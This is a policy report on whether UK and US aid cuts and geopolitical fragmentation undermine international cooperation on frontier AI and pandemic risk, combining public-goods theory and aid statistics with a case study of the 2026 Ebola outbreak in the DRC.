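# Do aid cuts and geopolitical fragmentation undermine global coordination on AI and biological risks?

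## What is being claimed, and why would aid cuts affect cooperation on technology?

Governments coordinate on dangers that cross borders by signing treaties, funding shared bodies such as the World Health Organization (WHO), agreeing on technical standards, and sometimes reaching unwritten understandings. This coordination has long covered epidemics and has recently begun to cover frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at any given time. Britain is now cutting its foreign aid and the United States has closed its main aid agency, USAID, while nationalist politics and great-power rivalry have grown. A common worry is that these changes leave governments less able to cooperate, making both AI and biological risks harder to manage.

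The worry combines two arguments that different people usually make separately. The first is about aid. In *Rethinking UK aid policy in an era of global funding cuts*, a paper for the London institute Chatham House, Puri and O'Sullivan (2025) argue that the cuts, together with weaker international institutions, threaten benefits that no single state can own, such as climate action and disease surveillance, the routine collection of reports, samples and test results that reveals an outbreak. The second is about technology. In *Why frontier technology governance is essential in an increasingly fragmented world*, an article for the World Economic Forum, Schive and Banin fear that strategic rivalry and polarised domestic politics will leave AI and biotechnology without common rules. They do not mention aid. Anyone who thinks aid cuts weaken cooperation on AI still has to explain how.

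### The terms

Aid here means official development assistance (ODA). The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, compiles the aid figures. Its *Official development assistance* defines ODA as grants or cheap loans from public bodies whose main purpose is the economic development and welfare of poorer countries. Military equipment, anti-terrorism work and most peacekeeping do not count. Donors usually state their aid as a share of gross national income (GNI), a country's total yearly income, and the United Nations target is 0.7 per cent.

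Aid is defined by its purpose, so a government that funds its own AI safety institute is not giving aid, and a smaller aid budget does not by itself shrink the institute. Total aid also does not closely track the money available for cooperation. Puri and O'Sullivan attribute much of the high spending of the early 2020s to Ukraine and to the cost of hosting refugees inside donor countries. A donor could cut either of these heavily without closing any laboratories abroad.

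Fragmentation is the splitting of international cooperation into rival or separate groups, with fewer rules and bodies that all states share. A fair assessment compares it with how the system that states built after 1945 actually worked. In *Governing Global Public Goods*, a brief for a club of former heads of government, Papandreou and Saraceno (2026) admire that system but concede that it preserved the hierarchies of 1945 and kept its promises to much of the world unevenly.

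In this report, nationalism means a politics that puts national sovereignty and advantage before obligations to other states and international bodies. A government can cut aid without being nationalist, for instance to spend more on defence. Disinformation is false claims spread to deceive, while misinformation is false claims spread by people who believe them. A legislator who objects that a treaty costs too much is spreading neither, and treating every objection as disinformation would make it impossible to measure the effect of real falsehoods.

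### Four routes from cuts to weaker cooperation

The claim is easier to test after splitting it into four routes:

- Capacity. Aid pays for laboratories, trained staff and surveillance in countries that cannot afford enough of them. When it stops, those countries can no longer do their part, however willing they are.
- Bargaining. Rich governments offer money, medicines or technology in exchange for things they want, such as pathogen samples or a signature on a treaty. With less to offer, they get less.
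- Institutions. Governments leave international bodies, or stay and starve them, particularly of core funding, the money for a body's general budget as opposed to projects the donor picks.
- Consent. Voters or leaders stop supporting international agreements, so that governments cannot or will not carry them out.

Only the capacity and bargaining routes begin with an aid cut. A government can leave an international body without changing its aid budget, although some payments to such bodies also count as ODA. The consent route may run in the opposite direction, since a government may cut aid because its public has turned against international commitments.

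### Three kinds of shared benefit

Every country benefits from the eradication of smallpox, whether or not it helped pay for it. Economists call such a benefit a global public good. These goods are prone to free-riding, because each country would like the others to bear the cost. Within a country, the state solves this problem by collecting taxes. The economist Scott Barrett explains in the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006) that states have no such remedy among themselves, because the United Nations cannot tax and states join treaties only if they choose to.

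How much harm one country can do by being unwilling or unable to contribute depends on how countries' efforts combine. Some goods, such as cuts in greenhouse gases, depend on the total of all efforts. Others depend on the best single effort, as when the United States worked out how to make polio vaccine and the whole world used that knowledge. For weakest-link goods, the smallest contribution determines how much everyone gets. Hirshleifer (1985), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, a correction to his 1983 paper on these rules, writes this as X = min(xᵢ), where xᵢ is member i's contribution and X is the amount available to all. Eradicating a disease is the clearest case, because the disease survives if one country fails to eliminate it.

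Suppose five countries contribute 90, 80, 80, 70 and 20 units of effort.

| Case | Total of all efforts | Best single effort | Weakest link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 340 | 90 | 20 |
| Lowest contributor falls from 20 to 10 | 330 | 90 | 10 |
| Highest contributor falls from 90 to 80 | 330 | 80 | 20 |
| Highest contributor transfers 10 to the lowest | 340 | 80 | 30 |

When the lowest contribution falls from 20 to 10, the total drops by only 3 per cent, but the weakest link drops by half. When the highest contribution falls by the same amount, the weakest link does not change. The last row is a simplified model of aid. Total effort is unchanged, but the supply of a weakest-link good rises by half for everyone, including the donor.

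Smallpox shows why the transfer can be necessary. On the figures Barrett uses, eradication cost about $100 million more than continued control and saved the world about $1.35 billion a year. He finds that countries had enough reason of their own to eliminate the disease once others were doing so, and that agreeing on a joint effort should have sufficed, except that some poor countries lacked the means. Those countries were not held back by free-riding, and a treaty obligation would not have supplied vaccinators. Anomaly (2009), a philosopher reviewing Barrett's book *Why Cooperate?* (2007), takes the general point to be that weakest links give every nation a reason, at least on the face of it, to support the development and stability of all the others.

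### Where outbreak detection and AI restraint belong

Outbreak detection is close to a weakest-link problem. New infections can appear in almost any country, and one that spreads for weeks in a district with no working laboratory will reach countries with excellent laboratories. But a neighbouring country may detect a missed infection in a traveller, so poor surveillance in one place usually delays detection without removing its whole benefit. Barrett also classes defence against a bioterrorist attack as a weakest-link problem, and he expects countries to spend too little on preventing a release and more on limiting the harm to themselves, for example by stockpiling vaccines. Vaccine research, by contrast, depends mostly on the best single effort, so the loss of one large research funder can matter more than the loss of many small ones.

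Restraint in frontier AI means that governments agree what they and their companies will not do, such as training a system beyond some level of capability or releasing it without tests. *Why Cooperate?* by Barrett covers mutual restraint in a separate chapter from the three kinds, so fitting it to the scheme takes some adaptation. Only states that can build frontier systems, or whose companies can, are able to break such an agreement, and the least cautious of them sets the level of safety for everybody. Restraint is then a weakest-link good among only a few states. If only the first two of the five countries, at 90 and 80, can build the systems, the level of restraint is 80. It stays at 80 even if the country at 20 falls to zero, but if the country at 90 falls to 10, the level for the whole world falls to 10.

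Aid has little to do with AI restraint. The United States and China do not rely on foreign aid to supervise their AI companies, and cutting a health programme in a poor country does not change what either can build. This is the main theoretical reason to expect aid cuts to harm outbreak detection more than AI restraint. Writers on AI tend to identify other obstacles to cooperation. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026), for example, points to geopolitical competition and technological blockades.

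Still, states other than the few that can build the systems matter. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) argues that checking compliance will probably need international cooperation, partly because the supply chain for AI hardware is global. That would involve the countries that make chips or the machines for making them. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) attributes some of the risk to competition between the firms developing these systems, within and across borders, so a government has to restrain its own firms before other governments can rely on its promises. Any capable country can also contribute to safety research. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) suggests that this research may be underfunded by default because countries can free-ride on one another's work, and proposes a joint international project to do it.

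Cooperation should be easier among a few countries than among many. Barrett's example is the Great Lakes, which the United States and Canada can keep clean by each promising to stop polluting only while the other does. The threat to resume is credible because either country would rather pollute than be the only one to stop. With a hundred countries the threat is not credible, because abandoning the effort to punish one offender would hurt the punishers more than it is worth. The situation of two or three AI powers is closer to the Great Lakes case than to climate talks, provided that each can see what the others are doing, which is much harder with computer code than with a lake.

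It is also unclear whether AI restraint is a shared benefit. Anomaly criticizes Barrett for stretching the idea of a public good to cover outcomes that some people do not want, such as a worldwide ban on therapeutic cloning. The same criticism could apply to AI restraint, because many people think slower AI development would do more harm than good, whereas almost nobody wants an Ebola epidemic. A government that refuses to slow down may be free-riding, or it may disagree that slowing down is beneficial.

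### The bargain at home

So far, each country has been treated as a single actor with one set of wishes. Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, drops that assumption. In his account, a head of government negotiates at two tables, one with foreign leaders and the other with the legislators, ministries, interest groups and voters whose support the leader needs. A deal has to pass at both. Putnam calls the set of deals that would pass at home a country's win-set, and a deal is possible only where the win-sets of all the parties overlap. A deal can fail at home without a vote, for example if trade unions refuse to work under an austerity plan that their government has agreed with its lenders. Leaders outside democracies face domestic constraints too, since generals or officials can have a veto.

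Suppose a rich government and a poor one are negotiating a pact on outbreak data. The poor country's parliament will accept it for at least $40 million a year, and the rich country's parliament will pay up to $60 million, so any price in between works. Then an election in the rich country produces a parliament that will pay no more than $30 million. No deal is now possible, even though the diplomats want the pact as much as before and the disease is just as dangerous. Nationalism can shrink a country's win-set, the range of agreements its parliament would approve, in this way. So can disinformation, if it persuades enough people that an agreement contains something it does not.

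Putnam distinguishes voluntary defection, in which a government breaks a promise because it benefits from cheating, from involuntary defection, in which the leader wants to keep the promise but cannot get it through at home. Fear of either can stop a negotiation, and involuntary defection may be the larger worry for long-lived problems. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) makes a similar point about AI, arguing that safety cooperation needs commitment over years or decades while elections keep bringing in leaders who prefer competitiveness. But domestic politics can also make agreements possible. At the Bonn summit of 1978, West Germany promised extra public spending, Japan promised faster growth and the United States promised to free its oil prices, and they kept almost all of these promises. Putnam found that in each government a minority already wanted the policy that foreigners were demanding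 and used the foreign pressure to win the argument at home. Even a nationalist government may contain officials who want an agreement on AI or disease and would benefit from outside support.

### What would count as evidence

The best evidence for the capacity route would be longer delays between an outbreak's first case and its detection in places that lost funding than in similar places that kept it. Outbreaks since the cuts, including the Ebola outbreak of 2026, allow some of these comparisons. The effect should be concentrated in countries that relied heavily on aid, so the first places to look are the 32 where, by Puri and O'Sullivan's count, aid equalled a quarter of all health spending in 2025. Evidence against the route would be that other funders or the countries themselves kept the laboratories running, or that a delay had nothing to do with money. The standard example of such a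 delay is China's handling of SARS, a new and deadly respiratory disease. *Incentives for surveillance and reporting* (2011) recounts that Chinese scientists had linked the outbreak to a new coronavirus by February 2003, but the government kept WHO teams out of Guangdong, the affected province, until early April, which more laboratories would not have prevented.

The bargaining route has a good precedent in the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. In 1990 its rich members agreed to cover poorer members' extra costs of complying, and the treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed out. Barrett credits this combination with bringing developing countries in. Good evidence of the reverse happening now would be that the governments that lost aid are the ones hardening their terms or declining to sign, or that a donor has withdrawn an offer. Bargaining would explain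 little if the same governments made the same demands before the cuts, or if the dispute were over something aid does not buy, such as patent rights.

It is easy to document that a government left an institution or stopped paying, but harder to show what the institution then stopped doing and whether other members made up the difference. The evidence from the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, is mixed. Other countries carried it out after the United States declined to ratify, but Australia also stayed out and Canada hesitated, and Barrett thinks the American decision affected both.

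Failed ratifications would support the consent route, as would negotiating positions that change after an election while budgets stay the same. Positions that survive a change of government would count against it. So would a leader abandoning a deal that the legislature was ready to pass, unless the leader's own convictions had changed.

The main difficulty is that one government may do several of these things at once, so its aid cut and its walkouts may share a cause without either producing the other. A rough comparison of Britain and the United States can help separate the two. Puri and O'Sullivan attribute the American cuts to ideology and those of most middle powers to strained budgets and defence needs, and they think many middle powers still see an interest in a working international system. Damage where Britain cut its money but kept participating would point to aid. If damage appears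 only where the United States also walked out, politics is the likelier cause, although the American cut is so much larger that its size might explain some of the difference. Dates also help, since a budget decision in 2025 cannot have caused a quarrel that had already stalled a negotiation in 2023.

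## How large are the British and American aid cuts?

Aid from rich countries fell by more in 2025 than in any other year on record. The OECD's *Preliminary official development assistance levels in 2025* (2026) puts the total at $174.3 billion, or 0.26 per cent of the donors' combined GNI, down from the OECD's 2024 figure of $215.1 billion, or 0.34 per cent. The fall is 23.1 per cent after adjusting for inflation and exchange rates. Some press reports, such as Malay Mail's *Global aid plunges 23pc to record low in 2025* (2026), give a 2025 total of $165.5 billion, which is the same amount at 2024 prices.

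The drop exceeded the OECD's forecast of 9 to 17 per cent, according to El País' *La ayuda al desarrollo registra el mayor desplome de su historia* (2026). Of the 34 donors on the OECD's aid committee, 26 cut their aid, and for the first time the five largest all did so in the same year.

| Donor | Aid in 2025 | Real change from 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | $29.1 billion | −17.4% |
| United States | $29.0 billion | −56.9% |
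| United Kingdom | $17.2 billion | −10.8% |
| Japan | $16.2 billion | −5.6% |
| France | $14.5 billion | −10.9% |
| All 34 donors | $174.3 billion | −23.1% |

The United States accounts for three-quarters of the total fall in aid. Devpolicy Blog's *The confederacy of cutters* estimates that American aid fell by about $37 billion, from $65 billion to $28 billion in 2024 prices. British aid fell by about $2 billion. So if the British and American cuts did damage in 2025, the American cut probably did most of it, except in places that relied particularly on British money.

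These figures are provisional and cover only broad totals, so they don't show how much of the fall was in disease surveillance. The OECD's detailed data, due in December 2026, should show which countries and sectors lost funding.

### How much of the fall was temporary spending coming to an end?

Between 2019 and 2023 aid rose by 32.7 per cent as donors responded to the pandemic and to Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Some decline was likely once those emergencies eased, and aid in 2025 was only 4.2 per cent below its 2019 level. Nearly a quarter of the American reduction was in aid to Ukraine, which the United States cut by 91.1 per cent, or $8.7 billion. European Union institutions more than made up the difference, mostly with loans, so Ukraine received more aid in 2025 than in 2024.

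But the fall went well beyond emergency spending. The OECD's measure of ordinary development programmes excludes humanitarian relief, debt relief and the cost of hosting refugees in donor countries. Donors' direct spending on these programmes grew by 24.2 per cent between 2019 and 2024, then fell by 26.3 per cent in 2025, the largest drop on record. Humanitarian aid fell by 35.8 per cent, and direct aid to sub-Saharan Africa by 26.3 per cent.

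Other donors did not fill the gap. Spain increased its aid by 10.7 per cent and Sweden by 9.6 per cent, while the United Arab Emirates, which is outside the committee, increased its aid by 55.5 per cent. But the twelve donors outside the committee that report to the OECD gave $13.3 billion in total, little more than a third of what the United States withdrew. Michigan Public (2026) reports that Manenji Mangundu, who runs Oxfam's work in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, had hoped Britain would step in after the American cuts, but Britain announced its own cut.

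Forecasters expect aid to keep falling but disagree about how much. The OECD projects a 5.8 per cent fall in 2026 and expects aid in 2028 to be 6.6 per cent below its 2025 level. The central forecast on Devpolicy Blog, based on policy documents and press reports for each donor, is $136 billion in 2028 at 2024 prices, about 18 per cent below 2025. The larger projected fall deserves some weight because the OECD's last forecast was well short of the actual fall.

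### The United Nations lost far more than the development banks

Core contributions to the United Nations system fell by 27.0 per cent in 2025, also a record, mainly because the United States cut its contributions to the UN by 87.2 per cent. Core support rose that year by 6.4 per cent for the World Bank and support for regional development banks by 11.9 per cent.

The difference matters for coordination because development banks mostly finance projects in individual countries, while UN agencies also collect outbreak reports, set health standards and host negotiations. WHO is one of these agencies, and its budget depends on the same governments. The 23 per cent headline figure therefore understates the loss to the bodies through which governments deal with one another. But the banks' good year may not last. Donors usually pledge money to them several years at a time, so a cut that a government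 has already decided on can take years to show.

### The closure of USAID

The Trump administration froze foreign aid in January 2025, cancelled most of USAID's programmes over the following weeks and closed the agency in July. The administration accused USAID of wasting taxpayers' money on programmes that did not serve American interests. The State Department took over the surviving programmes, including emergency relief and part of the work against HIV and malaria. It increasingly gives health aid through agreements with individual governments.

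American aid continued after USAID closed. The United States gave $29.0 billion in 2025, $135 million less than Germany, a gap small enough that the final data could reverse their ranking. The 2025 total includes the months when USAID was still winding down, so 2026 is the first full year without the agency.

The dollar figures don't measure the loss of USAID itself, whose staff knew the health ministries, laboratories and suppliers of the countries where they worked. A later Congress could restore the budget in a single vote, but rehiring those people and renewing their contacts would take years.

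### Britain's path from 0.7 to 0.3 per cent

British law sets an aid target of 0.7 per cent of GNI, which Britain met from 2013 to 2020. As DevelopmentAid's *UK to reduce aid to 0.3% of gross national income from 2027* explains, a government that misses the target only has to give Parliament its reasons, which can include economic, fiscal or foreign circumstances. A Conservative government lowered aid to 0.5 per cent in 2021, citing the cost of the pandemic. In February 2025 the Labour prime minister, Keir Starmer, announced a further cut to 0.3 per cent by 2027 to pay for defence.

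British aid is due to fall from £15.3 billion in 2023 to a planned £8.8 billion in the financial year 2027-28, a drop of 42 per cent, according to *UK aid spending to 2029* by the Independent Commission for Aid Impact (ICAI), the watchdog for British aid. The other common figure, a cut of about £6 billion a year, compares the 0.3 per cent budget with what Britain would have spent in 2027 at 0.5 per cent.

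Britain spends much of this money at home. OECD rules let donors count the cost of supporting refugees and asylum seekers during their first year in the country, and in 2023 that cost came to £4.2 billion, or 28 per cent of British aid. By 2025 the share was 18.4 per cent, according to Asianet Newsable's *UK Cuts Aid To Poorest Nations By £118 Million*, and total aid had fallen to 0.44 per cent of GNI. The Independent's *UK international aid spend falls to lowest level in nearly 20 years* (2026) puts the 2025 total at just over £13 billion. Separating refugee costs from other aid shows when the cuts reach programmes abroad.

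| Year | Total aid | Refugee costs in Britain | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | £15.3 billion | £4.2 billion | £11.1 billion |
| 2025 | just over £13 billion | £2.4 billion | about £10.7 billion |
| 2026-27 (planned) | about £10 billion | £2.2 billion | about £7.8 billion |
| 2027-28 (planned) | £8.8 billion | £1.8 billion | £7.0 billion |

Total British aid fell by more than £2 billion between 2023 and 2025, but refugee costs account for about four-fifths of that. Other aid shrank by only about £400 million before inflation, and is due to fall by another £3.7 billion by 2027-28. The £3.7 billion figure is somewhat too high because the plans omit some spending that the older totals include, such as certain research grants. ICAI puts the omitted spending at £881 million in 2025. Subtracting all of it still leaves a fall of about £2.8 billion, seven times the earlier one. Most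 of the British cut to programmes abroad therefore comes after 2025 and is unlikely to have caused problems that year, although programmes may have begun closing early once the government announced the cut.

The final size of the budget is also uncertain. In a written parliamentary answer in November 2026, the development minister, Kirsty McNeill, said the government had fixed aid budgets in cash and would not adjust them if the economy grew faster than forecast, so spending could be above or below 0.3 per cent (UK Parliament, *Development Aid*, 2026). The Center for Global Development calculates in *Will the UK Miss Its Much-Reduced Aid Target?* that Britain is on course to fall £412 million short of the target in 2027.

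### What Britain is cutting and what it is keeping

The British plans protect spending on Ukraine, Sudan and Palestine and concentrate most of the remaining country budgets on places in conflict or crisis. Eleven countries, including Kenya, Tanzania, Rwanda and Malawi, will each receive £5 million a year by 2028-29, and many will lose 80 to 90 per cent of their current allocation. Aid to the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which had an Ebola outbreak in 2026, will fall to £84 million a year, according to Civil Society's *‘Devastating picture’ as UK aid expected to fall to historic low* (2026).

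Britain is keeping more of its aid money for shared institutions. It has promised just over £3 billion to development banks over three years and £1.9 billion to global health bodies, mainly Gavi, which buys vaccines for poorer countries, and the Global Fund, which fights AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria. Its pledge to the Global Fund was £850 million, 15 per cent less than its previous one, according to Reuters' *UK pledges 850 million pounds for global disease fight* (2025).

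Two of the cuts are directly relevant to biological risk. In March 2026 the foreign secretary, Yvette Cooper, told the UK Parliament that Britain planned to stop funding the Pandemic Fund and the Global Polio Eradication Initiative. The Pandemic Fund, which the World Bank hosts, pays for laboratories, surveillance and trained health workers in poorer countries. Cooper explained that the government wanted to prioritise its most effective investments and would support the same aims in other ways. She also promised continued support for WHO.

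Britain's polio funding was typically £50 million to £100 million a year, according to Global Health NOW's *UK cuts imperil polio eradication* (2026), or less than 2 per cent of the planned reduction in British aid. But polio eradication, like smallpox eradication, is a weakest-link good, so even a small cut could do serious harm if it leaves one country unable to eliminate the virus. The damage depends on whether other donors replace the money and how much of the work Britain's support for WHO and Gavi can cover.

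### The governments' reasons and the critics' answers

The British government says it cut aid to fund defence, which Cooper called a "hugely difficult decision". Critics say the cut breaks a promise. Results UK (2026), a campaign group, recalls that Starmer opposed the previous government's aid cut in 2021, saying "it matters that we keep our promises to the world's poorest". Others dispute that the cut makes anyone safer. Sarah Champion, who chairs the parliamentary committee on aid, warned that the changes would "make the whole world more vulnerable" (Dunton, 2026, *FCDO sets out detail on overseas aid cuts*).

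The government does not deny that aid contributes to security. McNeill told the International Development Committee in *The work of the Minister for International Development* (2026) that health security is one of her five priorities. The disagreement is over whether an extra pound protects Britain better if spent on its armed forces or on clinics and laboratories abroad. That depends on which threats are most likely, and a reasonable person could give either answer after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Cutting surveillance, which is cheap and also protects the donor, is harder to defend than cutting aid in general.

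Strained budgets, which donors also cite as a reason for the cuts, limit aid but do not determine its size. In 2020, donor countries raised aid by 4.0 per cent even though their combined economy shrank by 4.1 per cent. In 2025 their economies grew by 1.7 per cent and they cut aid by 23.1 per cent. Governments borrowed heavily in the pandemic and have less room to borrow now, but that cannot explain why Spain and Norway increased their aid while others cut theirs.

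The third argument is that traditional aid makes countries dependent and treats their governments as junior partners. McNeill describes a shift from grants to expertise and from donor to investor. She told the committee that Africans in government, business and civil society had asked Britain for businesslike dealings in which each side states what it wants. ICAI accepts parts of the new approach. It welcomes the return to three-year budgets because constant changes since 2021 had reduced the value of British aid. It also considers the focus on countries in crisis defensible.

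However, ICAI doubts that investment can replace grants everywhere. Four of the eleven countries moving to £5 million a year are still low-income, and in one of them, Malawi, three-quarters of the population live on less than $3 a day. Britain's development investment company has struggled to find large investments in several of the eleven. The argument about dependence is strongest where a government can take over the cost of its own clinics. Having time to do so would help, but many of these countries face 50 per cent cuts in each of two consecutive years.

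The American argument about waste has a similar weakness. Waste is a good reason to close a bad programme, but cutting aid by more than half in a year leaves little time to identify the bad ones. The national interest argument for cutting aid is also weaker for infectious disease than for most other aid, because the donor benefits too, as the United States did from smallpox eradication.

Many critics object mainly to the deaths the cuts will cause. The best-known estimate, published in *The Lancet* in 2025, projects about 14 million additional deaths by 2030 if the American cuts last, based on past links between USAID funding and death rates. Such models estimate deaths from weaker health and relief programmes, not whether governments share outbreak data, keep their agreements or otherwise coordinate.

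## Did the cuts make outbreaks harder to detect?

The cuts probably made outbreaks harder to detect, but nobody has measured by how much. American cuts ended programmes that helped health workers in poor countries notice and report unusual diseases. In May 2026 the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) announced an Ebola outbreak that had probably been spreading for months, and it has since become the second-largest on record. The delay is consistent with the cuts having done harm, but it might have been long even with American money, because the virus belonged to a rare species that the local tests could not detect and it spread in a province with an armed conflict.

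### How an outbreak comes to light

Before the world hears of an outbreak, a health worker or neighbour has to notice an illness unusual enough to report, and someone has to take a sample and get it to a laboratory with the right test. If the laboratory identifies a dangerous disease, the national government announces it and informs WHO, which alerts other countries. A failure at the start can cause the longest delay, because nobody later in the process knows to look for anything.

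Health agencies judge the speed of outbreak detection and response by the 7-1-7 target, which WHO developed with the non-profit Resolve to Save Lives. It allows seven days to detect an outbreak, one day to notify the responsible authority and seven days to complete the first response measures, such as confirming the disease and treating patients safely. *Early Action Review of Detection, Notification, and Response Timeliness* (Kayiwa, Bbuye and colleagues, 2026) cites an assessment of 41 health events in five countries, of which 54 per cent met the detection target. Late detection is common, so one late discovery is weak evidence that the cuts did harm.

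American aid supported every step in the DRC. The table draws on two sources. Michigan Public's *U.S. aid cuts may have delayed detecting this Ebola outbreak* quotes the person who headed USAID's health office there from 2018 to 2023. *The cost of blind spots* (Mirugwe, 2026) is a commentary by a Ugandan public health researcher.

| Step | What has to happen | What American aid supported |
|---|---|---|
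| Suspicion | Someone notices strange illnesses or deaths and reports them | Training for health workers and communities |
| Sampling | Staff take a sample and store it properly | Training in storage and shipment |
| Transport | The sample reaches a laboratory with the right test | Shipping, sometimes by plane |
| Testing | The laboratory identifies the cause | Stronger laboratories and help from American experts |
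| Reporting | The government announces the outbreak and informs WHO | Systems for rapid reporting |

### What the cuts removed

In 2025 WHO surveyed 108 of its country offices, and about 70 per cent reported disruption to health services. An office could report disruption because clinics had run out of medicine, so the survey doesn't show how much of the disruption affected outbreak detection.

According to KFF's *Is The U.S. Stepping Up In The Fight Against Ebola?* (2026), an article from an American health policy organisation, USAID employed dozens of specialists in outbreak surveillance and response, and nearly all the agency's staff lost their jobs when it closed. By Mirugwe's figures, a single USAID programme called STRIDES was an investment of about $245 million in other countries' ability to detect disease. The State Department later issued waivers allowing outbreak programmes to continue,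 and some work restarted, but the organisations running them had already dismissed staff and stopped many activities, including work on Ebola in the DRC and Uganda.

Some of the closures were in Ituri, the north-eastern province where the 2026 outbreak began. The International Rescue Committee (IRC), an aid organisation, had used US funding there for treatment, disease surveillance and infection control, such as triage areas and safe waste disposal. Much of that funding ended in March 2025, and IRC (2026) reports that it then cut its work from five health areas of Ituri to two. Aid workers are often the first to notice an outbreak in a conflict zone, and Michigan Public reports that their funding fell from over $900 million in 2024 to $179 million in the first year of the Trump administration. The IRC blames the cuts for the outbreak's rapid growth. It is a reliable source on what it closed,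 but it had a reason to make that claim, because it depends on donors and was asking them for more money.

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which shared this work with USAID, may also face a cut. In a typical year, it receives about $2 billion for an HIV programme that also supports 1,700 laboratories and the training of local disease investigators. *New Plan Scales Back C.D.C.'s Work on Diseases Abroad* (Mandavilli, 2026) describes a State Department plan to replace that budget with a menu of 34 services that governments would choose from and pay for. Help with surveillance for new diseases would cost a large country such as the DRC $418,898 a year. Countries receiving more than $125 million in American aid would have to buy a minimum package, but it does not include this surveillance help.

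Officials told Mandavilli that about a third of the CDC's 60 country offices might close within three years. The State Department denied that its decisions were closing any offices and said it expected the CDC's overseas funding to rise. The plan was due to start on 1 October 2026, months after the DRC declared the Ebola outbreak, so it could affect only later outbreaks.

Most of the British cuts to programmes abroad had not yet been made when the virus began to spread, so the Ebola outbreak is mainly a test of what the American cuts did.

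### Where the time went in the DRC

The cause was the Bundibugyo species of Ebola virus, which scientists first identified in Uganda in 2007. There is no licensed vaccine or treatment for it. In *Operational epidemiology of the early phase of the 2026 Bundibugyo virus disease*, Akem and Oben (2026) reconstructed the early weeks from official reports, and most of the April and May dates below come from that paper.

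| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| January or February | First infections, judging by the virus's genes |
| 24 April | Earliest documented symptoms, in a health worker in Ituri |
| 5 May | Social media posts describe unexplained deaths, and WHO receives an alert |
| 8 May | Official alert at provincial level |
| 14 May | The national laboratory in Kinshasa finds Ebola in 8 of 13 samples |
| 15 May | The DRC declares an outbreak, with 246 suspected cases |
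| 17 May | WHO declares an international emergency |
| 29 November | 12,366 confirmed cases and 6,082 deaths in the DRC |

The last row gives WHO's figures as Infokava's *Ebola in Congo kills more than 6,000* (2026) reports them.

The laboratory result came 20 days after the earliest documented symptoms. It took 11 days for anyone to raise the alarm, three more for the official alert and another six for the result. The government then declared the outbreak within a day.

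The real delay was longer, because the health worker was almost certainly not the first patient. WHO officials said the virus had circulated for "a couple of months" and that the first confirmed death was on 20 April (Kresge, Kinzelmann and Kew, *Ebola outbreak likely started months ago, spread undetected in Africa*). Investigators are looking into a February funeral in the mining area of Mongbwalu, where relatives handled the body and more than 80 people attended, according to The Standard's *Ebola may have been spreading in DRC weeks before it was detected* (2026). The January or February date comes from a study in *Nature Medicine* that compared 21 usable virus genomes. The researchers consider that too few to date the start precisely, according to ERR's *Kesk-Aafrika ebolapuhang möllas varjatult mitmeid kuid*.

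Counting from February, most of the delay came before anyone sent a sample from this outbreak to a laboratory. The best-documented failure in the case against the cuts came later, during transport. Michigan Public reports that slow and improper shipments to Kinshasa, more than 600 miles away, held up testing and degraded samples, and USAID used to help with this work. But only nine days passed between the alert of 5 May and the laboratory result. Even if testing began in late April, as Michigan Public reports, perfect shipping would have saved perhaps two weeks out of several months. If the cuts caused most of the delay, they did so by leaving fewer people to notice the outbreak.

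There is some evidence against this too. Bhadelia, Gikandi and Lassmann (2026), in *Regional signals preceding the 2026 Bundibugyo virus disease outbreak*, found four reports of illness resembling Ebola in the DRC, Burundi and South Sudan in March and April. Investigators followed up each report. Initial tests were negative, and the public record does not show that anyone found the cause, although laboratories in Burundi tested for more than 200 pathogens. The researchers do not claim that these cases belonged to the Bundibugyo outbreak, but they think the reports point to a possible gap in what happens after the usual tests come back negative. So people in the region were still reporting at least some suspicious illness a year after the cuts.

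### A virus the tests could not see

The standard Ebola test in Ituri's provincial laboratory detects the Zaire species, which has caused most recorded outbreaks. Samples taken on 5 May tested negative, and other tests ruled out malaria, cholera, plague and several other diseases. *Known pathogen, unprepared system* points out that the Ebola test worked as designed. Investment over the previous decade had gone mainly into detecting Zaire, so the gap in detecting other species remained even when funding was generous. More funding with the same focus might not have closed it either.

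The wrong test and the loss of aid could still have made each other worse. Ituri's laboratory could not identify the virus on the spot, so identifying it depended on getting samples to Kinshasa, using transport that USAID no longer supported. Akem and Oben also found that it was hard to get samples to Goma, the nearest large city with a laboratory.

The disease was also easy to mistake for other illnesses such as malaria, which has similar early symptoms. Kayiwa and colleagues report that patients in Uganda mostly had fever and stomach trouble instead of the bleeding that health workers associate with Ebola. A trained nurse could have treated several of these patients without suspecting Ebola.

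Armed conflict in Ituri intensified in the months before the outbreak, making it harder to reach patients and move samples. WHO officials also blamed cancelled flights between Kinshasa and Bunia, the provincial capital. The conflict is much older than the aid cuts, but it probably makes the loss of aid groups more damaging, since these groups often work where the state is weak.

Distrust explains less about detection, because most of the evidence of it concerns the response. The most serious early incident came on 21 May, six days after the declaration, when people set fire to two treatment tents at Rwampara hospital while six patients were receiving care. However, rumours that the deaths had a mystical cause circulated before the laboratory result and may have kept some families from seeking care.

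The American withdrawal from WHO is another possible factor, separate from the aid cuts. The CDC learned of the outbreak on 14 May, one day before the declaration and later than it normally would have. Its laboratories might have helped if they had received samples in the first week of May, but they could not have helped in March, when nobody knew there was an outbreak.

### Uganda found the same virus in six days

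An infected traveller crossed from the DRC into Uganda on 8 May. A community leader alerted the Ugandan health ministry on 14 May, and the ministry confirmed the disease the next day and completed its first response measures by 16 May. Kayiwa and colleagues conclude that Uganda met all three parts of the 7-1-7 target. Uganda's outbreak ended with 20 confirmed cases, 15 of them imported.

Uganda detected its case quickly despite also losing American support, so the cuts did not make fast detection impossible. But Uganda's task was easier, because its detection time was counted from when the traveller crossed the border, and he went to a private hospital in the capital. Ugandan officials had also heard informally about suspected cases in Ituri, so they knew what to look for. By the same measure, counted from the earliest documented symptoms, the DRC took 11 days to detect its outbreak, four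 more than the target.

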